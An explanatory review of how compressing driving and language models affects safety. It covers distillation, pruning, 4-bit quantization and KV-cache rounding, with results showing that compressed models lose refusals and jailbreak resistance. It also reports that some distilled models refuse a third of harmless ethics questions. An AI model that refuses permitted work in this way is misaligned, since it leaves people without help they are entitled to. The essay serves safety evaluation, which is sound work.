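Quantization without retraining can severely degrade a driving network. In *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) reduced the weights and intermediate results of a camera-based driving network to four bits. The network's success rate in dense simulated traffic, in a town and weather it had trained on, fell from 82% to 34%. Quantization-aware training brought it back up to 62%.

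Park and colleagues got it to 80% by giving extra weight to critical moments. To find them, they blurred one part of the picture at a time, measured how much the original network's action changed, and选 selected the most sensitive fifth of the data. They based this approach mainly on robot arms, where rounding hardly affected most movements but caused large errors at a few, such as gripping a bowl. They saw a similar pattern in driving. The toy-car results also fit this pattern, since lane following still worked at INT8 but stop-line handling did not.

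Lower precision did less harm in Li, Liang and colleagues' *FlashDrive* (2026), which speeds up Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model with 10 billion parameters. FlashDrive uses 4-bit weights for the language part but keeps the part that produces the car's path at 16 bits, because that part is the most sensitive to numerical error. Together with several other changes, this cut the time per decision from 717 milliseconds to 151. A car moving at 13 metres per second therefore travels about 2 metres during each decision instead of 9.

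In 100 simulated scenes, the collision rate fell from 19% to 15%, and the share of runs in which the car left the road from 41% to 32%. A difference of four collisions in 100 could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also retrained part of the model and reused earlier calculations, so the result supports the combination of changes, not 4-bit weights alone.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) pruned the same model. It ranked the model's units by their estimated contribution to the written reasoning and, separately, to the planned path. The two rankings diverged in the later layers, so pruning based on only one could remove units that are important for the other. The paper's method keeps a unit if it matters for either. With 24% of the parameters removed, the model drove about as well as the best versions pruned by other methods. At 30%, it degraded much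 less than any of them.

Other methods deteriorated sharply between the 24% and 30% levels, so a good result at 24% is little evidence of a good result at 30%. In closed-loop examples, some pruned versions failed to stop for a light that was turning red and ended up 64 to 104 metres past the line. The choice of data may also matter. Kim and colleagues estimated each unit's importance from 100 short clips, and a unit needed only for a rare hazard will look expendable if none of the clips contains that hazard.

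### Compressing what the model remembers

A developer can also keep the network the same size and give it less to process. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a model that looks back over five seconds of video, which it needs at an all-way stop to remember who arrived first. Forty images produce 6,400 tokens, the units in which the model reads its input. The method keeps recent images in full and condenses older ones, which reduces the total to 1,424 tokens. During training, the condensed version has to contain enough information to predict what the driver did next, so the model learns to keep the details that affect driving.

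The compressed model took 377 milliseconds per decision instead of 1,254, which makes it 3.3 times as fast. Liang and colleagues then tested its driving in 910 simulated scenarios and found it on a par with a model that remembers only two seconds:

| | Two-second memory, uncompressed | Five-second memory, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 499 ms | 377 ms |
| At-fault collisions | 4% | 5% |
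| Left the road | 28% | 27% |
| Either of these | 32% | 32% |

This is good evidence that compression can preserve ordinary driving, and its 910 scenarios make it far stronger statistically than eight runs per task. But the 3.3-fold gain and the safety comparison refer to different models. The closed-loop results do not include the uncompressed five-second model, so they do not show what compression itself changed. Compared with the model in the table, the gain in speed is only about a third. The collision rates are close, but with 910 scenarios the compressed model's true rate could be nearly three percentage points higher.

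The simulator also had too few reconstructed intersections with stop signs to test stop-sign behavior in closed loop. On recordings of such intersections, the compressed model planned to roll through without a full stop about 7% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the uncompressed five-second model. It also succeeded more often at planning to drive on after a stop, about 68% of the time compared with 61.9%. Both results are encouraging, but they come from planned paths that start at the recorded car's position, so they don't show whether a car that fails to set off would correct itself a moment later or stay at the line, as one version of the toy car did.

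### What Waymo says about its students

Waymo adapts one large model into three teachers. One drives, one simulates traffic and one, the Critic, looks for poor driving. Waymo distils each into a smaller student because the teachers are too big to run in the car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles. It designed the onboard system to mirror the large model's structure and says this makes distillation more effective. A student with matching parts can presumably copy the teacher's intermediate results as well as its final path.

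Scores on recordings might also be more informative when the two models share the same structure. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which open-loop error, measured on recordings, predicted closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not across different designs. But that research varied the amount of data and computing, and pruning or rounding may degrade a network differently.

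Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls replaying recorded data insufficient, because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. Waymo also uses large-scale closed-loop simulation and has the Critic examine both simulated and real driving, so that the driving model is not "grading its own homework". This only partly solves the problem, because the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same large model. If that model misunderstands an unusual barrier, the car may drive into it, the simulator may misrepresent it and the Critic may miss the error. Crash reports and complaints from the public avoid this weakness because they do not depend on the model.

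Waymo says distillation retains the large models' superior performance, but it has published no figures comparing the student's performance with the teacher's. It also does not say how much smaller the student is or in which situations it drives worse. Tesla has not published such a comparison for v14 Lite either.

The omission matters less for Waymo's present fleet, because the teachers are too large to run in the car and Waymo's driverless record therefore reflects the onboard models. It becomes important when a company distils a smaller student for cheaper hardware and wants to rely on what it knows about the teacher or an earlier student. The company could then run both models through the same closed-loop scenarios and publish the number of collisions, red-light violations and missed stops for each. Even a slow teacher can be tested this way, because the simulator can pause while the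 teacher computes.

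## What a smaller language model inherits from its teacher

Developers who need a language model that runs on a phone, or costs a tenth as much per answer, often distil it from a larger one. The student usually improves at the tasks in its training data, but whether it still refuses harmful requests depends largely on which prompts the data includes and how the teacher answered them.

### The distillation loss

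A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which distillation compares with the teacher's. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a standard form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = (1 − α) × CE + α × KL(teacher ‖ student)

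CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the reference answer in the data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier in the example of a car that can stop, slow down or carry on. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts compared with the reference answer. Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5.

The divergence depends on its direction. If the teacher refuses a request with probability 0.99 and the student with 0.90, the divergence is 0.071 in the form above and 0.144 with the two models swapped. The swapped form penalises a student more for doing something the teacher almost never does, so it might seem the safer choice. But either form compares the models only on the prompts in the training data:

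KL = Σ w(x) × KL(x)

Here w(x) is prompt x's share of the training data, and KL(x) is the divergence on that prompt. If a prompt never occurs, w(x) is zero and the student's answer to it doesn't affect the loss.

Suppose a developer distils on 10,000 questions about recipes, travel and spreadsheets. Two students give identical answers to all of them, but one refuses to help plan a burglary and the other helps. Their losses are equal, so training doesn't favour the one that refuses. A student may still refuse because it already did so before distillation, or because it generalises from something else it has learned, but the loss doesn't train it to refuse or prevent it from losing that behaviour. Likewise, if none of a browsing agent's training pages contain hidden instructions, the student isn't trained to ignore them, even if its teacher does so reliably.

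### Whose text the student learns from

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text it did not write, usually the teacher's answers. If the developer keeps the teacher's probabilities secret, the student can only copy the text, and the loss is the cross-entropy with the teacher's answer as the reference. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

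The difference matters once the student makes a mistake. Suppose the teacher always opens with a refusal when someone asks for help with a burglary. A student trained on those answers never sees what to do after opening with "Sure, here's how". On-policy training covers that case because it uses the student's own answers, which sometimes open that way. If the teacher would then break off with probability 0.60 and the student with 0.05, the divergence at that point is about 1.15, so training pushes the student strongly towards breaking off. Distilled driving policies also lack examples to learn from when they drift into positions that the teacher's drives never reached.

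Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) point out in *aiXamine* that on-policy training requires the teacher and student to divide text into tokens in the same way, because otherwise their probabilities can't be compared correctly. On-policy training also doesn't fill gaps in the prompts. If no training prompt is about burglary, the student writes no bad answers about burglary for the teacher to correct.

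### How harmless training erodes refusals

Budathoki and colleagues distilled three teacher-student pairs of models on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion. Each student had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment shows what a student loses during distillation as well as what it fails to learn from its teacher.

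The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each student answered in two test collections, first SORRY-Bench and then HarmBench. A chat template is the set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. For the column without a teacher, the researchers trained the student only on Dolly's reference answers.

| Student | Before training | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template | Distilled, plain text |
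|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 26.7 / 12.2 | 30.9 / 39.8 | 28.7 / 22.5 | 27.4 / 29.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 16.0 / 11.6 | 51.4 / 19.6 | 53.2 / 13.3 | 19.2 / 14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 36.3 / 17.7 | 41.0 / 30.8 | 41.7 / 31.9 | 34.9 / 17.8 |

With the chat template, distillation made every student less safe on both collections, and Gemma answered more than three times as many SORRY-Bench requests as before. Gemma also got better at harmless tasks, where its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22 to 30.

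Training without a teacher reduced safety about as much as distillation did on SORRY-Bench, though less on HarmBench for Llama and Gemma. Much of the loss therefore comes from further training on harmless data, where every example shows the model answering. The same weights produce both answers and refusals, so an update that makes the student more willing to answer questions about recipes can also make it more willing to answer questions about burglary. Budathoki and colleagues repeated the distillation with the divergence reversed and with a mixture of both directions, and the damage persisted. This would be expected from the formula, since neither direction adds harmful prompts.

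Distilling on plain text protected refusals mainly when requests came in the chat template, the format that the training left alone. In tests that used the template, Qwen's answer rates hardly changed and Gemma's rose only slightly. When the researchers sent the SORRY-Bench requests as plain text, the students distilled on plain text answered far more of them than the original models did: 51% compared with 35% for Llama, 41% compared with 20% for Gemma, and 58% compared with 45% for Qwen. A developer that uses this remedy should test both formats, since a program that calls the model directly may leave out the template's markers.

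The researchers also gave teacher and student different formats. They concluded that the student's format matters most, but their figures suggest that the combination matters more. Gemma answered 51.4% of SORRY-Bench requests when both models used the template, 18.3% when only the student used it, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. Mismatched formats may have weakened everything the student learned, including useful skills.

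Some of the damage is visible inside the network. Harmful and harmless prompts produce different patterns of activity in a model that refuses, and the average difference between these patterns defines a direction. After distillation with the template, Gemma's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to the original, where 1 means no change, and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it had halved. After distillation with plain text, the similarity was 0.99. But Llama's gap shrank by only about a tenth while its HarmBench rate more than tripled, so a developer can't rely on this measurement to detect the damage.

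### What happened to DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek-R1 is a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Deniz and colleagues compared more than 120 models, including several smaller ones distilled from R1. The table shows scores out of 100, where higher is better, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and for the model of the same design distilled from R1.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | R1's student |
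|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences with deliberately altered wording | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Classifying sentences in unusual styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Handling harmful requests safely | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

R1's student handled plain harmful requests much less safely than Llama. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Despite being less safe, it was no more willing than Llama to answer harmless requests.

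Deniz and colleagues emphasise the fall from 56.9 to 2.6, which they call a collapse of robustness. That test has little to do with refusals. The model has to judge, for example, whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another, after someone has altered the wording to mislead it. Most of these tasks have two possible answers and one has three, so random guessing would score between 33% and 50%. A model that was merely easy to mislead would be unlikely to fall to 2.6%. The student more probably failed to give answers that could be scored. The researchers cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens, and a student that reasons at length may often have reached that limit before giving its answer.

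Their explanation is that R1's students learned off-policy, and that copying the teacher's exact text makes a student so certain of its answers that a small change in wording can flip them. This can happen, but minimising the training loss doesn't require it. If a teacher labels a sentence positive in 70% of its answers and the student trains on many of them, the student's loss is lowest when it also labels the sentence positive 70% of the time. Extreme certainty arises when the student trains on only one or two answers per prompt and memorises them. Another of R1's students, built on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6 on the same test, which is strong evidence against a general collapse.

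The researchers also compared the networks' internal activity on 50 altered sentences. R1's Llama student had an average similarity of 0.09 to the original, compared with 0.83 for a student from the Cogito family, which was trained with a different method called IDA. R1's distillation evidently changed the network far more. But a network about to start a long chain of reasoning, whether or not it is fragile, will differ from one about to give a one-word answer.

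Cogito's method made Qwen 2.5 14B more robust to altered wording, while R1's student on the same base model scored only 7.9. On Llama 3.1 8B, Cogito's method moderately reduced robustness. The choice of training pipeline can therefore matter a great deal for the same base model. Because the comparison is between whole pipelines, it doesn't show that writing its own text protected Cogito's student.

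### How students copy mistakes

A student that learns its teacher's answers also learns some of its errors. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) measured how many errors in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* by training more than 4,000 small networks on images, sounds and text. For each student, they also trained control networks that had no real teacher, because two networks that learn from the same data agree on many answers anyway. They calculated how much more often the student agreed with the teacher than the best control did.

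The effect was strongest in Nano-GPT, a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions by up to 10 percentage points, and agreement with its correct ones by just over 2. With a student half as wide as the teacher, the largest increases were 6.3 points for wrong predictions and 1.9 for correct ones.

Part of this imbalance arises because agreement on errors has more room to increase. A control is less likely to match the teacher's errors than its correct predictions, since a prediction can be wrong in many ways. If a control already matches 90% of the teacher's correct predictions but only 40% of its errors, distillation can add at most 10 points of agreement on the correct predictions and 60 on the errors. A student can also copy errors and still be more accurate overall. Nano-GPT's students reached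 58.3% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for controls trained without a teacher.

In a further test, Mason-Williams and colleagues gave a teacher a deliberate fault by training it on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". They then distilled it into students with different values of α. On clean test text, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times. Students trained without a teacher wrote it about 106 times, presumably as the start of words such as "that", and so did students distilled with α at 0.1. The count rose to 199 at 0.5 and to 436 at 0.9, where "tha" was more common than "the".

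The loss explains why the fault appears so suddenly. For each possible answer, training pulls the student's probability towards

(1 − α) × y + α × p

where y is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for any other, and p is the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives a wrong answer 0.60 and the right one 0.40, the student's targets are 0.30 and 0.70 when α is 0.5. It has absorbed some of the error but still prefers the right answer. When α is 0.9, the targets are 0.54 and 0.46, and the student now prefers the wrong one.

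A student that copies a teacher's text has no such protection at any value of α, because the teacher also wrote the reference answer. If the teacher wrongly helps with a harmful request, the training data include that help as the correct answer.

These networks are tiny compared with chat models, and in several of the image tests the students resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did. Students were often at least as accurate when the teacher was replaced with one that gave every answer the same probability. A developer therefore can't assume that a student with better scores has learned the teacher's judgement.

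Flattening the teacher's probabilities (raising the temperature) reduced the copying of errors but did not eliminate it. For the half-width student, the largest increase in copied errors fell from 6.3 points to 2.2, while the increase in copied correct predictions fell from 1.9 points to 0.1.

### Refusals that made students easier to jailbreak

One way to try to make a student model safer is to include harmful prompts in its training data, along with a safe teacher's answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, trained three students to copy them, and tested the students on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher gave an unsafe answer to those test prompts 3.1%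 of the time.

| Unsafe answers | Before distillation | All of o1-mini's answers | Plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Copying all the answers made Gemma and Qwen less safe. Llama's small rise could be due to chance. Gemma's result is a particular problem for developers because the student ended up less safe than both its teacher and the model it was before. A developer could not have used the safety record of either one to set a limit on how badly the student would behave.

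Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more sophisticated answers had made the student models less safe. Another model classified 57% of o1-mini's replies as plain refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which engage safely with a sensitive subject. Examples include a careful account of a controversial historical event or a role-play that stops short of anything dangerous. When the researchers trained only on the plain refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally. Gemma still got worse, but by 7 points instead of nearly 17.

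A large model can presumably give answers close to the limit of what is safe because it can judge where that limit is. A student that copies those answers may learn to engage with the subject without learning when to stop. But the experiment doesn't prove that these borderline answers made the student less safe. Removing them also cut the training data by more than a third, and perhaps took out most of o1-mini's few unsafe answers. Training on a random sample of the same size would show how much of the improvement came from the choice of which examples to remove.

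The experiment does cast doubt on another explanation the researchers propose, that the students gave unsafe answers because they forgot much of what they knew, including their earlier safety training. All the students did get worse at school mathematics. Llama's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 70% to 63% after it copied all the answers, but it fell to 61% after it copied the plain refusals, when it had become much safer. General forgetting therefore can't be the main reason for the unsafe answers, at least in Llama.

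The students' behaviour also diverged in Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data. Llama gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in both. Qwen had often replied to Swahili with nonsense, and distillation made its replies in both languages more coherent and more often unsafe. A model that can't understand a harmful request can look safe until training improves its command of the language.

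### Better privacy and more refusals

The plain refusals show that a developer can make a student safer by choosing what it copies. Safety can also improve in one respect without anyone aiming for it. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with versions trained to reason step by step. Some learned by distillation from a stronger model, some from examples of written reasoning, and some by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

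To test privacy, the researchers put the personal details of five people in the prompt and asked the model for them. In one version, the prompt also contained three examples of someone disclosing such details. In another, it contained three examples of someone refusing. The table shows averages for the original models and two of the training routes.

| | Original | Distilled | Trained on reasoning examples |
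|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks details after examples of disclosure | 96.5% | 49.7% | 88.2% |
| Leaks details after examples of refusal | 22.4% | 5.1% | 82.7% |
| Refuses harmless questions about ethics | 0.5% | 32.0% | 82.7% |
| Gives stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

Distillation did best of the three routes on privacy, but the distilled models still leaked personal details half the time under pressure. They also refused nearly a third of harmless ethics questions, which the originals almost always answered, and were twice as likely to give a stereotyped answer.

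A general tendency to refuse could explain both the better privacy and the unnecessary refusals. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a simple way to separate caution from judgement. Let R be the share of harmless requests that a model answers and S the share of harmful ones that it refuses. Their formula is

ln(R / (1 − R)) + ln(S / (1 − S)) = K

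where K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. If K stays fixed, a model can refuse more harmful requests only by refusing more harmless ones as well. For example, a model that answers 95% of harmless requests and refuses 90% of harmful ones has a K of 5.14. If training makes it more cautious without improving its judgement, and it now refuses 98% of harmful requests, it will answer only 78% of harmless ones.

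More caution can't explain all of Kini and colleagues' results. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, the distilled models' safety score fell from 80% to 20%, so four times as many attacks succeeded. The same models also refused more harmless questions. The formula doesn't apply exactly because the two tests use different kinds of prompts, but the results suggest that the models had become worse at telling harmless questions from attacks, which is the opposite of what a developer would have concluded from the privacy results alone.

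As a warning sign, the researchers recommend measuring how far a model's answers have moved during training. They again use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the same model before and after training. A large value justifies more careful testing, but it doesn't show whether the model got worse. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic language, the divergence was 357 for a distilled model and 346 for one trained by reinforcement learning. Yet the average toxicity score rose by less than 3 points across the distilled models and by nearly 14 across those trained by reinforcement learning.

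Kini and colleagues compared the routes using models that various developers had already released and had trained on different data. A model trained on written reasoning is also a kind of student if a stronger model wrote the reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence about these particular models than about distillation as a method.

### Coverage, capacity and mismatch

The evidence is strongest for missing coverage, meaning that the training data lack prompts that a student should refuse. The students of Budathoki and colleagues could refuse before distillation and had the same number of parameters afterwards, so a lack of capacity for refusals can't be the whole explanation. Training on the same harmless data without a teacher reduced safety on SORRY-Bench by a similar amount, so the teacher wasn't the main cause there. But adding harmful prompts isn't enough. In the o1-mini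 experiment, the students saw thousands of them, and two still became less safe until the researchers changed which answers the students copied.

Limited capacity probably affects how much safety a student loses, since Gemma 2 was both the smallest of o1-mini's students and the worst affected. Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating the distillation with larger students. Unsafe answers still rose, by 8.4 percentage points in Llama 2 13B, 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 in Qwen3 14B. In the cleanest comparison, between the two Qwen3 models, the rise was 2.6 points with 8 billion parameters and 0.9 with 14 billion. That fits the capacity explanation, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence.

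Increasing the student's capacity made it copy more of the teacher's errors. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened their text student from 10% of the teacher's width to 100%, the extra agreement with correct predictions grew about 2.4 times, while the extra agreement with errors grew more than five times. A wider network can reproduce more of its teacher's peculiarities. A developer that uses a slightly larger student to preserve refusals should therefore check more carefully for the teacher's known faults.

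Du and colleagues predict that student models must be above a minimum size to keep the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones through repeated distillation. In their theory, each smaller student starts with less of this ability, and the teacher restores part of it. If the student loses more than the teacher can restore, repeated distillation eventually erases the ability. Otherwise, it settles at a stable level. This matters to a company that distils each generation of small models from the last. However, the researchers checked only the trade-off formula against data, using an existing model with an adjustable refusal threshold, and did not distil any models. The theory also assumes that the teacher guides the student on both harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't describe training only on harmless material such as recipes and spreadsheets.

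The least tested explanation is the mismatch between the teacher's text and the student's own. It is plausible because a student that never practises recovering from a bad opening may not recover from one. But R1's and Cogito's students differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of this mismatch. Zhang and colleagues also cite concurrent research in which matching the teacher's probabilities harmed safety more than copying its text did, so a richer signal from the teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student.

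A direct test would use the same teacher, student and prompts, and vary only whether the teacher or the student writes the training answers. Running it with and without harmful prompts would also show how well on-policy training preserves refusals when the training data lacks such prompts. Until someone runs this test, developers have better reason to add harmful prompts with clear refusals, and sensitive but harmless prompts with helpful answers, than to expect on-policy training alone to preserve refusals.

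## Lowering precision and removing weights in language models

Distillation can weaken refusals because it trains a model on new data. Quantization and pruning can also weaken them, even though they often involve no further training. Many 4-bit copies refuse whatever the original refused, but others refuse far fewer harmful requests while answering ordinary questions as well as before. Researchers have not found a reliable way to identify these copies without testing their refusals.

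### What rounding methods preserve

Instead of rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value, many post-training quantization methods run the model on a small sample of ordinary text, called calibration text, and choose rounded values that keep each layer's outputs close to the original ones. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the error that such methods minimise as

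E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

Here W is a layer's weights, X is the inputs that reach the layer from the calibration text, and Q is the rounding. E is the sum of the squared differences between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. Some methods round only the weights, so Q(X) = X.

Suppose a unit has two weights of 0.34, the permitted values are multiples of 0.1, and both inputs are always 1 in the calibration text. The original output is 0.68. Rounding both weights to the nearest value gives 0.6, while rounding one to 0.3 and the other to 0.4 gives 0.7, which is closer. GPTQ, a widely used method, relies on this effect by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate each time it rounds some. AWQ, another common method, reduces the rounding error on the weights that multiply the largest inputs.

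Suppose a request for help with a burglary produces inputs of 1 and −1. The original output is 0, and rounding to the nearest value also gives 0, but the weights of 0.3 and 0.4 give −0.1. Those weights were better on the calibration text but are worse on this request. E doesn't include this error because it covers only the calibration text, which was 128 samples from Wikipedia in the experiments by Wee and colleagues. As with distillation on harmless prompts, nothing in the method favours a version that still refuses.

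A low E still helps preserve refusals indirectly, because a layer that behaves almost as before on ordinary text will often do the same on other text. But a low E doesn't guarantee good predictions even on ordinary text. *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* reports that minimising the error layer by layer is poorly aligned with minimising the whole model's loss.

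Developers usually check a quantized model's predictions with perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Wee and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim that perplexity is a misleading guide to safety. They reduced the weights and intermediate results of Llama 3.1 8B to four bits with six existing methods, and the four methods with the lowest perplexity also had the four highest safety scores, in the same order. Tests of refusals give clearer evidence, because their safety test grades answers to questions about safety, and a model that loses general ability will probably do worse on those too.

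### Stable quality and lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a developer can skip safety tests when a model keeps its quality after quantization. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format. It included six models from four families in GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, at up to seven levels of precision. Another 11 versions used AWQ or GPTQ at four bits.

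Every combination went through the same quality and safety tests. The quality tests included summarising, answering questions and writing code, and were scored by how closely each answer matched a reference answer. The safety tests included harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar looked for versions whose refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while their quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points.

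Nine versions met this description, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B, the main quality score did not change, while refusals fell by 20.9 points. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose by 8.5 points and refusals fell by 68.2 points.

The quality tests missed these losses because they did not measure refusals of harmful requests. The 8.5-point increase is also suspicious, since rounding a model's weights is unlikely to make it much better. A change in the length or style of its answers may have brought them closer to the reference answers.

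Two more of the AWQ and GPTQ versions, both made from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, declined in both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem. The table shows the results by format. Its last column uses a second measure of refusals, in which another AI model judged each answer.

| Format | Versions | Large loss of refusals at stable quality | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge |
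|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The quantization method mattered more than the number of bits. The 4-bit GGUF versions changed about as little as the 5-bit ones on this measure, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after further checks. AWQ and GPTQ, which also use four bits, did far worse.

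The two measures of refusals do not fully agree. The judge found no change above 51.4 points under GPTQ, so the 68.2-point figure must come from the other measure, which apparently looks for typical refusal phrases. Such a measure can miss refusals that are worded unusually, and the dangerous versions began their refusals in more varied ways. By the judge's measure, the 3-bit version among the nine would not have reached the 10-point threshold. But the changes under AWQ and GPTQ are large enough by either measure that the main finding holds for those formats.

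Kadadekar also compared each quality score with each safety score. In each of the 36 pairings, the two scores rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. This would be unsurprising if quality and safety were unrelated, because six coin tosses all come up the same only about 3% of the time. It is still a good reason not to substitute one for the other.

The study has two main limits. First, its largest models have about 7 billion parameters, and Kadadekar leaves models of 13 and 70 billion as an open question. Second, both judges were AI models and could share the same mistakes, even though one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the other on 89.9% of them.

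Medical tests show a similar pattern. Among the models in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B kept its accuracy best, but it refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and only 30.7% at four. A hospital that chose this model for its stable accuracy would still have lost some of those refusals.

### Rounding the attention cache

All of these versions had rounded weights. An operator can also round the numbers that a model produces as it processes text. For every token, each layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the layer uses to draw on earlier text when it processes later tokens. The model stores them in the key–value cache (KV cache) to avoid recomputing them.

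The key-value cache grows with the length of the conversation. A model with 32 layers, each storing 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value, needs about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. The cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes up 13 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the 16-bit weights of a model with 8 billion parameters. At four bits, the cache would take up about 3.3 gigabytes.

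Rounding the weights introduces the same errors for every prompt, while rounding the cache introduces new errors with each text. Someone other than the developer may also be the one rounding the cache, since a company that hosts the model can compress it without changing the weights that the developer tested. Cache quantization is now a production default in widely used serving software, according to Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*.

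In the same study, Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. They left the weights at 16 bits, reduced the precision of the cache step by step, and counted how many of the original refusals turned into answers. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Precision at which refusals began to collapse | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 bits | 90.3% at 4 bits |
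| Mistral 7B | 4 bits | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 bits | 51.6% at 3 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 bits | 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 bits | 91.8% at 2 bits |

No single setting below 8 bits was safe for all the models and still saved much memory. Refusals can also drop abruptly. Gemma lost 0.8% of its refusals at three bits and nearly all of them at two, so a test at three bits would not have revealed the problem at two bits.

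Xu and colleagues call the collapse silent because perplexity can miss it. Mistral 7B's perplexity was only 3% higher when the model had lost 15.2% of its refusals. The collapse was not silent in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose perplexity was 1,803 times as high at six bits, and anyone who looked at its output would have noticed. Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite error, since its perplexity rose to 31 at three bits while it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. An operator who relied on perplexity would therefore have approved Mistral despite its weakened safety and wrongly concluded that Llama had lost its own.

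Refusal loss can vary widely between 8-bit setups. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit integer cache. In real serving software with 8-bit floating point, it lost 7.1% in one format and 30.3% in another. The format with the 30.3% loss uses five bits for the exponent and only two for the fraction, so between 1 and 2 it can store only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to where the information needed for refusals is stored. Suppose one number in each key ranges over 60 units, and another, which matters for refusals, ranges over 2. If the whole layer shares one 4-bit scale, that scale has 15 steps of 4 units each, and the second number's entire range fits inside a single step. If the second number had its own scale, the steps would be 0.13 units wide. Separate scales help less in a model where refusals depend on the numbers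 with the widest ranges, because a shared scale already suits those numbers.

Their experiments partly support this. In each model, they gave a separate scale to every number in the layer where rounding did the most harm. This prevented all of the lost refusals in Gemma 2 9B and about half in Qwen 2.5 7B. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit less well. Separate scales helped at its worst layer, but giving small groups of numbers their own scales throughout the model made it lose more refusals than before. The researchers attribute this to refusals that depend on many layers at once. Yet rounding a single layer removed more than 10% of refusals for only three of Llama's 32 layers, compared with eight of Qwen's 28.

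### Four-bit weights and pruning on small devices

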